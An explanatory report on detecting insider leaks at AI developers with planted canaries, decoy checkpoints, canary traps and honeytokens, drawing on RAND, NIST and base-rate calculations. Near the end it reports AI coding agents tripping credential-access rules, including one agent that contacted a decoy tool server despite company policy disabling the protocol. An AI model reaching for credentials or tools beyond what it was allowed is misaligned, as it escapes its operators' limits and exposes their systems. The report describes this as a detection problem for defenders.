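# Detecting Insider Leaks at AI Developers with Planted Canaries

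## What planted canaries are and what insiders can leak

A planted canary is a false or specially marked item that an organisation places among its real material so that the item's use or reappearance reveals a leak. Suppose a company that trains large AI models keeps a folder of checkpoints, the files in which it saves a model during and after training. A security engineer adds a fake checkpoint with a plausible name and size, filled with random numbers. No experiment uses the file, and nobody has a reason to open it. If someone uses a researcher's account to copy it, the server alerts the security team, who can then ask the researcher about it.

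Frontier AI companies have a lot to lose from leaks because their staff, contractors and partners work every day with trained models, unpublished research methods and internal findings about safety. How well canaries detect a leak depends heavily on which of these secrets is leaked and who leaks it.

### Where the idea comes from

Map-makers used canaries long before computers. They put invented towns and streets on their maps, and if a rival's map showed the same ones, the rival had clearly copied them. Officers at MI5, Britain's security service, fed a piece of information to one suspect and nobody else, then watched whether the other side acted on it. They called this method the barium meal, after the drink that makes the gut visible on an X-ray.

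The novelist Tom Clancy supplied the other common name, canary trap, in *Patriot Games* (1987). Each recipient gets a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked version points to its recipient. Clancy's hero writes six versions of every summary paragraph and gives each of 96 numbered copies its own mixture. Four such paragraphs allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 mixtures, more than enough for 96 copies. If a newspaper quotes only two of the paragraphs, there are just 36 possible combinations, which leaves two or three recipients under suspicion on average. Three paragraphs give 216 combinations, enough to single out one copy. The hero therefore makes the paragraphs lurid to tempt a reporter into quoting them word for word.

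In computer security, a "honeytoken" is a fake record, credential or file with no legitimate use, so accessing it raises an alert. The word dates from 21 February 2003. Defenders already used honeypots, fake computers set out for intruders to attack, and the security specialist Augusto Paes de Barros asked on a mailing list why they should not do the same with accounts and documents. The honeypot researcher Lance Spitzner forwarded the message to a second list the same day, in *HoneyTokens* (Spitzner, 2003). He then did most to spread the term, through a July 2003 article hosted by the security company Symantec (2003).

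Spitzner's standard example is a fake medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" in a hospital database. The hospital has no such patient, so an employee who opens the record is very probably snooping. Detailed rules about who may read what are hard to maintain with hundreds of authorised users and perhaps millions of records, and they produce many mistaken alerts. The example only partly applies to AI developers. Hospital staff know they may open only their own patients' records, but a researcher who looks into a colleague's checkpoint folder may be breaking no rule unless the company has already restricted access to it.

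Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues later adapted the idea specifically to catch insiders. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, they proposed filling systems with decoys, which are believable but false documents that serve as honeytokens. The decoys were meant both to detect theft and to make a thief who knows that some of the documents are fake spend effort sorting them.

### Three ways to learn of a leak

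An access alert works inside the organisation. The insider has to touch the fake item on a system that the defender watches, and someone has to read the alert. In Spitzner's article, a database reports any query for the fake record, or a network sensor searches traffic for a fake credit card number that occurs nowhere else. Encryption hides the number from such a sensor, so Spitzner also describes an operating system module that reports every attempt to read the file. With any of these methods, the alert arrives before or while the material leaves, so this is the only kind of canary that gives the defender a chance to stop the loss.

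It also produces false alarms, which are alerts or attributions that point to someone who leaked nothing. Backup software can trigger an alert by reading every file in a folder, and so can a curious employee. Spitzner conceded that an employee who opens a fake research plan may just be confused, and that the company needs other evidence to establish intent. The weight an alert deserves depends on the base rate, which is the share of people in the group who are leakers.

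People disagreed early on about whether competent thieves would open decoy files. An April 2003 news report, reposted by the mailing list Information Security News, quoted the hacker Adrian Lamo as unworried, because Lamo went only after information that other people frequently sought access to, and checked that it was real. Spitzner replied that the checking should not matter, since the alarm should go off anyway. That reply does not address Lamo's other precaution. A thief who follows colleagues' habits never reaches the fake file, and an insider knows those habits far better than an intruder does. Spitzner argued that honeytokens suit insiders precisely because insiders know where the valuable material is and will go there. Both arguments can be right, since someone browsing for whatever looks valuable may well hit a decoy, while someone who wants one particular file and already has permission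 to read it has no need to go near one.

A beacon is code or a link in a file that signals the defender when someone opens or uses the file. A typical beacon is a hidden link to a tiny image on a server that the defender controls. When a thief opens the document, the program displaying it requests the image, and the server logs the time and the internet address. By then the thief already has the file, but the defender may learn of the loss within hours and get some idea of where the file went.

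The thief can easily prevent that signal. In *WiP*, a study of layered deception, US Navy researchers Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024) note that a beacon may never fire if the thief reads the file offline. They also cite a test of a PDF from Thinkst, which supplies ready-made honeytokens. The testers found the disguised link both by examining the file's contents and by watching which internet addresses their computer tried to look up. Many employees of an AI developer have the skills to do either. Beacons are also awkward in model files because a file of bare numbers runs no code when a program loads it.

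A copy-specific mark, or fingerprint, is a hidden difference that identifies one copy of a document or model. The canary trap relies on such marks. A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden mark that shows who owns or made an item, and it identifies a single copy only if it differs between copies. A copy-specific mark is useful only if the insider leaks a marked copy, enough of the mark survives retyping or paraphrase, and the material reappears where the defender can see it. The defender must then recognise it and still have the list of who received which version. Identification therefore comes after the loss, sometimes years later. Recipients can also collude to defeat the scheme by comparing their copies to find or blur the marks.

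Even a clean match identifies only a copy, which may have passed through several hands. In a Canadian case, Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) named the political party whose copy of the voter list another group had used. That narrows an inquiry to one organisation but doesn't show who handed the list over. A defender can also give everyone the same false item, as the map-makers did. If the item reappears, that proves something leaked but doesn't show who leaked it. Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, describes a simple version that puts false names and email addresses in an internal database. Mail that arrives at one of those addresses shows that the list has leaked.

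Canaries supplement monitoring that many companies already run. Access logs record which account opened which file and when. Data-loss prevention software inspects outgoing channels such as email and uploads, and blocks material that matches its rules. Anomaly detection learns each account's normal behaviour and flags large departures from it, such as a sudden rise in downloads. Canaries are useful alongside these tools mainly because they produce few alerts. Spitzner contrasted the 5,000 alerts a day that an ordinary detection system might generate with the 5 or 10 from a honeypot, though these were round numbers in an email, not measurements. He advised against using honeytokens alone. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from building their own detectors, in *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*. They argued that thieves often spot and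 avoid a stand-alone trap, so they combined decoys with monitoring of computers and networks.

### What there is to leak

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and argued that their size makes theft easier to notice. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to cross a connection of 100 megabits a second, which leaves time to act on an alert. A developer can also keep weights on servers and off laptops. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so the developer can give them an interface that never releases the weights. A decoy checkpoint works well in this setup because few people have a reason to open its folder, and copying a model looks quite different from running one.

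Failing to detect the theft would have serious consequences. RAND's researchers estimated in 2024 that a thief with the weights would need only two more things to use the model without restriction: computing power, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture (its structure before training). The architecture is also far easier to steal than the weights, because many more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

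That puts architecture among the algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also includes training methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it cheaply. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and a thief needs only one of the three. Some insights can leak without a document. Experts at the RAND workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

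An insider who leaks information in conversation doesn't have to open a file, so neither an access alert nor a beacon can be relied on to go off. The insider can still pass on a false detail, such as a training setting that the company has altered for one team, and RAND includes canary traps of this sort among its stricter measures. To detect the leak, the company must then see the detail elsewhere, but a competitor that uses a stolen recipe in private training runs may never publish anything that reveals it. Competitors also discover genuine techniques independently, so seeing one elsewhere proves little. A pointless or mistaken detail is much better evidence because, as with an invented town on a map, others are unlikely to come up with it independently.

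Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their account of how insights escape on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts. The account is informed opinion about what could happen at AI developers, and it does not estimate how often any kind of leak occurs.

Safety details are unpublished information about safeguards, their weaknesses, evaluation results and incidents. A memo that describes how to get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker, but the same memo could easily also describe a serious accident that the company has kept quiet and that regulators or the public perhaps ought to know about. Such material is short and easy to paraphrase, so it is about as hard to trace as an insight. But someone who wants to be believed about an accident has a reason to hand over the original document, which still contains its marks.

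Planting falsehoods among safety details is riskier than planting a fake checkpoint. A colleague who finds an invented incident may act on it, and if it reaches a newspaper, the public reads a false report about a real safety question. Varying the wording slightly between copies avoids most of that danger, but paraphrasing removes the mark.

### Who leaks

In the context of leaks, an insider is a person with authorised access, whether an employee, a contractor or a partner's employee, who discloses material without permission. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, collected about a dozen definitions of the word. Some require current access to computers, while others include former employees, contractors and business partners. The broader definitions suit AI developers because a researcher who resigns still knows what they learned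 on the job.

Recruited spies are the hardest insiders to detect with canaries. An intelligence service may bribe or threaten an employee, or train someone for years before they apply for the job. The spy has expert help and can read stolen files offline, where most beacons don't work. Most copy-specific marks don't help either, because the people who receive the files will not publish them. That leaves the defender with access alerts, which can catch a spy who has to search for files and opens a canary in the process.

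Canaries are more likely to catch a departing employee who copies files to take to a competitor or a new company. People who collect material in their last weeks may well take whole folders, including any decoys inside. This doesn't apply to what they remember, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not even recognise that something they know is proprietary.

A careless colleague may leak information unintentionally, by saying too much at a conference or sending a work file to a private account. Sometimes a stranger has steered the conversation toward sensitive topics, which intelligence officers call elicitation. Participants in the RAND workshop consistently ranked human routes like these as more concerning than technical ones. Someone who is merely talkative doesn't go looking for secrets, so they have no reason to open a decoy.

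When a press source passes documents or facts to a journalist, the material resurfaces in public. Copy-specific marks depend on this, but a reporter can still defeat them by paraphrasing carefully.

The whistleblower may do the same things as the press source, or may go to a regulator, to expose what they believe is wrongdoing. Taxonomies of insider threats usually classify whistleblowers as malicious insiders. Homoliak and colleagues follow that convention only for classification and don't take a side, noting that one may also see such disclosures as loyalty to the country or to society. An access alert looks the same for a thief and a whistleblower. If a company plants decoys among its incident reports, the first person to open one may be an employee gathering evidence for a regulator.

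## What security experts recommend and what AI developers disclose

The most detailed public advice on guarding a frontier AI developer's secrets comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, and includes planted canaries. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, adds canary traps and copy-specific marks. Both recommendations rest on expert judgement, and neither is supported by a test or a case from an AI company.

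### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers sort defences into five security levels. Each level is a set of measures that should probably stop one class of attacker, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five classes for algorithmic insights, so a given level refers to the same attackers in both reports.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Canaries the level adds |
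|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | None |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Honeypots |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Closely monitored honeypots, canary traps, marks for each user or team |
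| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | None |

RAND's researchers first include insiders at level 3, though they warn that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company at level 2. They group insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

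An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to guard against, since a state's resources belong at level 4 or 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think such a person would be difficult to detect even with every level 4 measure in place. The main defence they propose is to encrypt each group's secrets under separate keys, so that one recruit can reach only one area of research.

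The levels are cumulative, and the measures for insights add to those for weights, so a company at level 3 for insights should already have honeypots. But a company may choose different levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which would mean closely monitored decoy checkpoints but no canary traps.

### A fake copy of the weights

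RAND's one-paragraph entry on honeypots describes a company that puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. The company sets an alert to go off if anyone opens the files. It may then learn of an intruder before the real weights are stolen, or at least sooner than it otherwise would.

Because no employee has any business on the server, the decoy mostly catches outsiders, along with insiders who go beyond their permissions.

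The researchers list honeypots under threat detection, separately from the insider-threat programme they recommend at the same level. That programme consists of background checks, screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and training staff to report suspicious behaviour. To support the training, they cite a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

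RAND mainly recommends making the weights hard to copy, even for insiders who have permission to use them. Researchers would run their code on a server that limits outgoing data to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth of the file or less, since compressed or partial copies of a model may still work, but copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

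They also allow at most 100 people to run arbitrary code through the restricted server, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Limits like these give anyone investigating an unauthorised copy a short list of suspects before checking any canary.

The honeypot entry ends with a caveat that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective". It doesn't include their reasons or how many there were. One likely reason is that honeypots would miss the kind of thief Adrian Lamo described, who takes only what colleagues also use. Yet at level 4 the researchers recommend adding "high-quality and heavily monitored" honeypots. That would make sense if the doubters had mainly seen unconvincing decoys and unread alerts, though this is a guess.

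### Why canary traps come a level later

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend canary traps, which are slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents. A match with leaked material may point to a user, a group or a compartment, which is a closed group of people with access to one set of secrets. This recommendation is at level 4, as is a separate one to mark copies of critical data for each user or team. Level 3 already includes watermarks on documents but does not require them to differ between recipients.

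The 2024 report puts honeypots at level 3 and canary traps at level 4, a difference that its sorting rule doesn't explain. RAND's researchers put each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. Disgruntled employees are level 3 attackers, and any of them could pass on a training recipe, so under this rule canary traps would also belong at level 3. The researchers also considered how measures depend on one another, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to balance protection against cost. Both considerations could have moved canary traps up to level 4.

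The simpler explanation is that fake checkpoints are easier to plant than altered recipes and disrupt less work. A fake checkpoint sits apart from real work, while an altered recipe sits among documents that people use every day. If the false setting affects training, a colleague may waste an expensive run on it. If it looks like a typo, someone may correct it and destroy the mark. A security team can plant a fake checkpoint on its own, but it needs a researcher's help to invent a wrong setting that is both believable and harmless.

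Canary traps also depend on keeping the versions apart. In a company where teams share documents freely, one group's version soon reaches another, and a leaked copy points to the wrong people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal compartments with lists of authorised members at level 3. At level 4 they add separate encryption for each compartment and remove most shared databases. These changes make canary traps much more practical. A company with eight compartments could make just eight versions of a recipe, although a match would identify only a compartment, not a person.

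Placing canary traps at level 4 fits poorly with the attackers which that level adds. Those are state agencies, which don't publish what they steal, whereas employees who talk to journalists already belong to level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company could reach level 3 with a recognisable corporate structure, but that level 4 would probably change how it operates, with exit searches, travel restrictions and monitoring of what employees write to each other. A company that stopped at level 3 would lack the canary best suited to press leaks. It could still adopt canary traps early, since the researchers say their levels are a rough guide and not a checklist.

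### What the experts' judgements can show

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Only two specialized in insider threats. The researchers stress that a measure's inclusion in the report doesn't mean every expert supported it. They also found more agreement about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones contribute most to security. Honeypots could therefore be on the list even if few of the experts thought they mattered much.

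Brass-Gershovich and colleagues first asked participants to complete worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences worked, then held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part in the exercise, ten in person and ten asynchronously. Three of them listed human intelligence, the recruiting and running of spies, as their expertise, while one listed AI research and one AI safety. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They later took comments on a draft, including from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

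The experts answered yes or no on whether each kind of attacker could use a given method and whether the company could counter it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then subtracted the defence's strength from the attacker's capability to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

A score built this way measures agreement among experts more than the degree of risk. If 14 of 20 experts say an insider could leak a recipe in conversation, the score is 70 per cent whether those 14 consider the leak almost certain or barely possible. With only 20 experts, one changed answer also moves the score by five percentage points.

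The method is still useful for finding gaps, because specialists from different fields can point out routes that a company has overlooked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six methods of attack that the 2024 list lacked, including elicitation and leaks by former employees. The experts' shared concern about insiders and spies is also good evidence of what worries practitioners. But the method can't show how often a canary trap catches a leaker or implicates the wrong person, because measuring that requires planting canaries and counting the results.

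RAND's level 3 calls for an elite outside team to attack the company, with employee credentials so that the team can act as insiders. The company could use this exercise as a modest test of its decoys by not telling the team about them, then recording how many the team touched and how long the security staff took to respond. The results would be better evidence than a poll of opinion, though the company would learn more about hired attackers than about real employees, who know their colleagues' habits and have their own reasons for leaking.

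### Open monitoring and hidden traps

RAND recommends telling staff about some security measures and hiding others. At level 3, the company should make employees aware that it monitors their interactions with the weights, because this may deter theft. At the same level, most employees should not know about the honeypots or be able to review which ones are in use. At level 4, most employees should also be unable to see the code and documentation for several of the monitoring systems.

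A company can follow both pieces of advice by announcing that it monitors the weights but not how, since a warning deters only people who hear it and decoys catch only people who don't recognise them. It could also announce that it uses decoys without saying where they are. This might deter more people, but it would also make a careful thief more cautious. The experiments with decoy files bear on which effect is larger.

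The people who run backups, storage and internal search must know which files are decoys, or their software will keep setting off alerts. These people often have the widest access in the company, so the employees best placed to steal files are also among the most likely to know which ones are decoys. A company can reduce this problem by dividing the list of decoys among several people, though this causes more false alarms.

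Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI coding assistants and research tools with broad access may show employees information from compartments they are not permitted to enter. These tools could also interfere with canaries. An assistant that searches a whole file system might open a decoy for someone who only asked a general question. It might also quote one team's altered recipe to a member of another team, and if that person leaked it, the mark would point to the wrong team.

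### What government guidance adds

US government guidance includes decoys as an optional defence. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as SP 800-53, describes decoys as components built to attract attacks so that defenders can detect, deflect and study them. Its entry on tainting, which the Open Security Architecture page copies, covers false data that reveals a theft. NIST leaves both entries out of its baselines, the minimum sets of controls for government systems, even for the most sensitive class, so each agency decides whether to use them.

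A 2021 NIST supplement, SP 800-172, fits an AI developer's situation better because it deals with skilled and persistent attackers who want sensitive but unclassified information. One of its requirements is to confuse and mislead adversaries by technical and procedural means, and NIST's examples include tainting and disinformation. Organisations choose which means to use, and the requirement does not cover how to investigate an employee who sets off a trap.

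For insider programmes, RAND's researchers refer companies to the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The steps they list for these programmes are screening people, training them to report suspicious behaviour, and warning them of the consequences of a breach, none of which involves a decoy.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a government standard or other authoritative guidance wherever one directly addresses a measure. For marks that differ between users or teams, they cite a May 2025 fact sheet on AI data security from the US National Security Agency and its partners. They cite nothing for canary traps. A developer that wants to plant altered recipes therefore has NIST's general approval for deception, but no official instructions for using it on its own research staff.

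### What developers disclose

Anthropic has come closest to a public commitment. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards the company promises for more capable models, Anthropic planned to lay traps for potential attackers and expected to use deception techniques against intruders, but didn't describe the traps. In May 2025 the company revised the policy so that this security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The commitment is therefore evidence that Anthropic uses honeypots against intruders, but only weak evidence that it uses canaries to detect leaks by staff.

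Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) links the protection of a model's weights to the dangerous capabilities the model reaches, and measures that protection against RAND's security levels. RAND's benchmark includes honeypots from level 3 upwards. But a company can aim for a level without adopting every measure RAND lists, so the framework doesn't show that Google DeepMind has planted honeypots.

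The most specific account of a leak-tracing method concerns OpenAI and doesn't involve canaries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, a February 2026 summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company's internal affairs to a custom version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool looks for files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The account comes from one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker.

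A search like this needs no preparation and works on genuine documents that nobody marked. However, it only shows who had access to the information. If 300 people belong to the Slack channel where a fact appeared, the search returns all 300, and the real source may have heard the fact over lunch. A canary trap could divide those 300 into smaller groups, but only if the company had varied the message before the leak. The two methods would work well together because a model that can search every internal document could also compare a leaked passage with each recipient's version.

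The tool also needs a starting point that OpenAI can see, which in the reported procedure is a news article. In October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that the company suspected them of passing model designs to an outside expert over the encrypted messaging app Signal, and that the three deny wrongdoing.

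Slack and email searches don't find Signal messages. A canary trap wouldn't have helped either, unless someone at OpenAI had seen what the outside expert received. An access alert might have gone off earlier, but probably not if the researchers had permission to read the designs for their work.

How widely a company shares its documents affects all of these methods. Radar Digital's *OpenAI*, a November 2026 summary of a Reuters investigation, describes five sources' concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools at the company. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. If access was broad, a search for everyone who could have read a leaked document would return a long list, and an employee who opened a decoy could reasonably say they were just looking around.

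None of these disclosures shows whether frontier AI developers plant canaries to catch their own staff. A company that follows RAND's advice hides its honeypots from most of its employees, so it is unlikely to describe them in a public document. It could safely disclose less revealing facts, such as whether it uses decoys, how many alerts they produced in a year and how many were false alarms.

Outside auditors may soon be able to ask for such figures. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover theft and leaks by insiders or only the testing and release of models.

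## The probability of catching a leaker and of suspecting the innocent

No AI developer has published how many alerts its decoys produce or how many are false alarms, so an estimate has to start from the chance that a leaker touches a decoy and the chance that an innocent colleague does. The latter has the larger effect because a company employs thousands of innocent people and perhaps one leaker.

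### How likely a leaker is to touch a decoy

Suppose a server holds N files, d of them decoys, and an insider opens k different files at random. Mathematicians write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k files out of N. To miss every decoy, the insider must choose all k from the N − d real files, and there are C(N − d, k) ways to do that. Dividing one number by the other gives the chance of missing them all, so the chance of touching at least one decoy is

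1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k).

With 1,000 files, 10 of them decoys, the formula gives these results:

| Files opened at random | Chance of touching a decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 67 | 50% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 205 | 90% |

Decoys therefore work best against people who browse. An employee who goes through whole folders in their last week soon opens 100 files. Someone who wants one training recipe and knows roughly where it is may open only five, and has a 95 per cent chance of missing every decoy. Adding decoys is a poor remedy, because about 130 of the 1,000 files would have to be fake to give an even chance of detecting this person, and colleagues would keep opening them.

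Real insiders don't choose files at random. If each decoy is three times as tempting as a real file, the risk of being caught for a thief who opens five files rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. If the thief opens only files that they already use at work, the risk is zero however many decoys there are. Homoliak and colleagues describe an older division of malicious insiders by how well they know the system. Masqueraders use somebody else's account and have to search, while traitors already know where to look. An AI developer's own researchers would mostly be traitors in this sense if they leaked.

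### Why most alerts point to innocent people

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

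Axelsson then applied the argument to a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting about 10 records, so about 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. Even if a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000, it also raises about 10 false alarms, which is a third of its total. If the security officer gets 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, about 2 per cent of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then.

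The same calculation for a canary needs figures that nobody has measured at an AI developer, so the following inputs are invented:

- The company has 3,000 staff, one of whom is a leaker.
- The leaker touches a decoy within a year with probability 0.6, which is what the formula gives for someone who opens nearly 90 of the 1,000 files.
- Each innocent person touches one within a year with probability 0.005.

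The company can expect 2,999 × 0.005, or about 15, innocent people to set off an alert each year, against 0.6 leakers. The chance that an alert points to the leaker is

0.6 / (0.6 + 15) ≈ 4 per cent.

An alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that the employee who triggered it is the leaker from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 26. But a manager who dismissed everyone who touched a decoy would dismiss about 25 innocent people for each leaker.

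The example also favours canaries in two ways. It assumes that a leaker exists. If there is only a 10 per cent chance of one in a given year, about 0.4 per cent of alerts are right. It also assumes that researchers rarely open unfamiliar files. Opening one at random carries a 1 per cent risk of hitting a decoy, so the example's probability of 0.005 corresponds to each researcher opening one such file every two years. If they each open five a year, about 150 researchers will hit a decoy, and again only about 0.4 per cent of alerts are right.

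The formula applies equally to innocent people and thieves, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.005 exists only if innocent people have no reason to browse files outside their work. This is the main reason to combine decoys with restricted access.

A smaller group helps for the same reason. If the leaker is one of 50 people working directly with the weights, which is RAND's limit, the other 49 would trigger about 0.25 false alerts a year, and an alert would be right about 71 per cent of the time. The US Energy Department similarly cut its lie-detector screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. An AI developer can restrict access to weights more easily than access to algorithmic insights, which many more people need to know.

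### Waiting for a second touch

The company can also make alerts more reliable by acting only when the same person touches two decoys. Suppose it adds a second decoy system with the same odds as the first, and touches on the two are independent. The leaker then touches both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An innocent person does so with probability 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, which across 2,999 people comes to one false alarm every 13 years. An alert is now right about 83 per cent of the time, but the company misses the leaker in 64 per cent of cases.

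That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that innocent touches are independent, which is unlikely to hold. A search tool that opens one decoy on someone's behalf will probably open the other as well. A curious person who looks into one unfamiliar folder is more likely than others to look into another. The table shows how the result changes as innocent touches become correlated.

| Rule for raising an alert | Chance of catching the leaker | Innocent people flagged per year | Chance that an alert is right |
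|---|---|---|---|
| One decoy | 60% | 15 | 4% |
| Two decoys, independent touches | 36% | 0.075 | 83% |
| Two decoys, 10% of innocent people who touch one also touch the other | 36% | 1.5 | 19% |
| Two decoys, 50% also touch the other | 36% | 7.5 | 5% |
| Two decoys, all also touch the other | 36% | 15 | 2% |

If half of the innocent people who touch one decoy also touch the other, the company loses 24 percentage points of detection and gains almost nothing. In the worst case, its alerts are less reliable than with one decoy. Actual detection could be higher than 36 per cent, though, because a thief who browses heavily enough to hit one decoy will often hit both.

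A company can make innocent touches less correlated by choosing decoys so that no single habit or program would reach more than one of them. For example, a fake checkpoint on a storage server and a fake password in a chat channel make a better pair than two fake checkpoints in neighbouring folders.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long a defender should wait before acting. How long an AI developer can safely wait depends on the secret. Where outgoing data moves at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour, a week's delay would let out 67 megabytes of a file measured in terabytes. A training recipe is so much smaller that it could leak many times over in the same week.

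### What touches decoys by accident

Some innocent touches come from people. An employee may be curious about a folder with an exciting name, or may search for "evaluation results" and open every result. Many more come from software, such as backup programs, search indexers, and security scanners that check files and accounts for weaknesses. These programs may run under an employee's account, in which case the log shows the employee's name.

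The best-documented example is Defender for Identity, a Microsoft product that monitors an organisation's directory of user accounts. Customers can set up fake accounts there as honeytokens. Originally, an alert went off when somebody tried to sign in with one. According to the release notes, Microsoft extended the alert in September 2022 to cover looking up the account in the directory, though part of the change didn't work until November.

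On 29 November, an administrator posting as DefenderAdmin (2022) reported in *Honeytoken alerts FP* that about 185 computers had set off a honeytoken alert in under a week, with no sign of an attack. Before that, the alert had appeared only during planned mock attacks and had been accurate. A second administrator listed 258 and 217 alerts for two kinds of lookup and 20 for sign-in activity. Another participant blamed vulnerability scanners, device-management software and people using an ordinary Windows command. The software company Liongard has a support page for customers whose honeytoken alerts come from its inventory program.

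In February 2023 Microsoft split the honeytoken alert into five and let customers exclude particular sources. A month later it began switching off one of the lookup alerts, because some older systems query honeytoken accounts as part of their normal work. It withdrew that alert in June 2024, according to Microsoft's *"Honeytoken was queried via SAM-R alert" retires June 30, 2024* (2024). By then DefenderAdmin had removed the honeytoken, judging it no longer useful.

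The episode is a clear case of correlated touches, since one change to the trigger produced alerts from 185 machines at once. We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it because none of the administrators gave the size of their network.

AI coding agents, which read whole repositories, are a newer source of false alarms. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of data from June 2026 on Windows computers where agents had set off security rules written for intruders. Measured by the number of computers affected, rules against accessing stored credentials made up 56.2 per cent of the cases in which the software blocked the agent. In one case, an agent ran a command that lists the credentials saved in Windows. The data covers behavioural rules rather than honeytokens, and it doesn't show how often agents set off those rules. But fake credentials are among the most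 common honeytokens, and an agent that searches for credentials is likely to find the fake ones.

Thinkst, the honeytoken supplier, now sells a detection tool based on this behaviour. Its *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduced a decoy configuration file for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. The file points to a fake server whose tools seem to offer passwords for other services. Customers can choose to be alerted when an agent connects to the server, or only when it tries to use one of the tools. Thinkst advises organisations that already use the protocol to choose the second option because it produces less noise. It also found that an agent in a Microsoft code editor read the file and wrote its own commands to contact the server, even though company policy had disabled the protocol in that editor.

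That finding is useful against an intruder's agent, but it makes leakers harder to identify, because an AI developer that plants such a file will also see alerts under the names of researchers who only asked an agent for help with their code. The stricter trigger removes some of those alerts but misses a thief who copies the file without using it.

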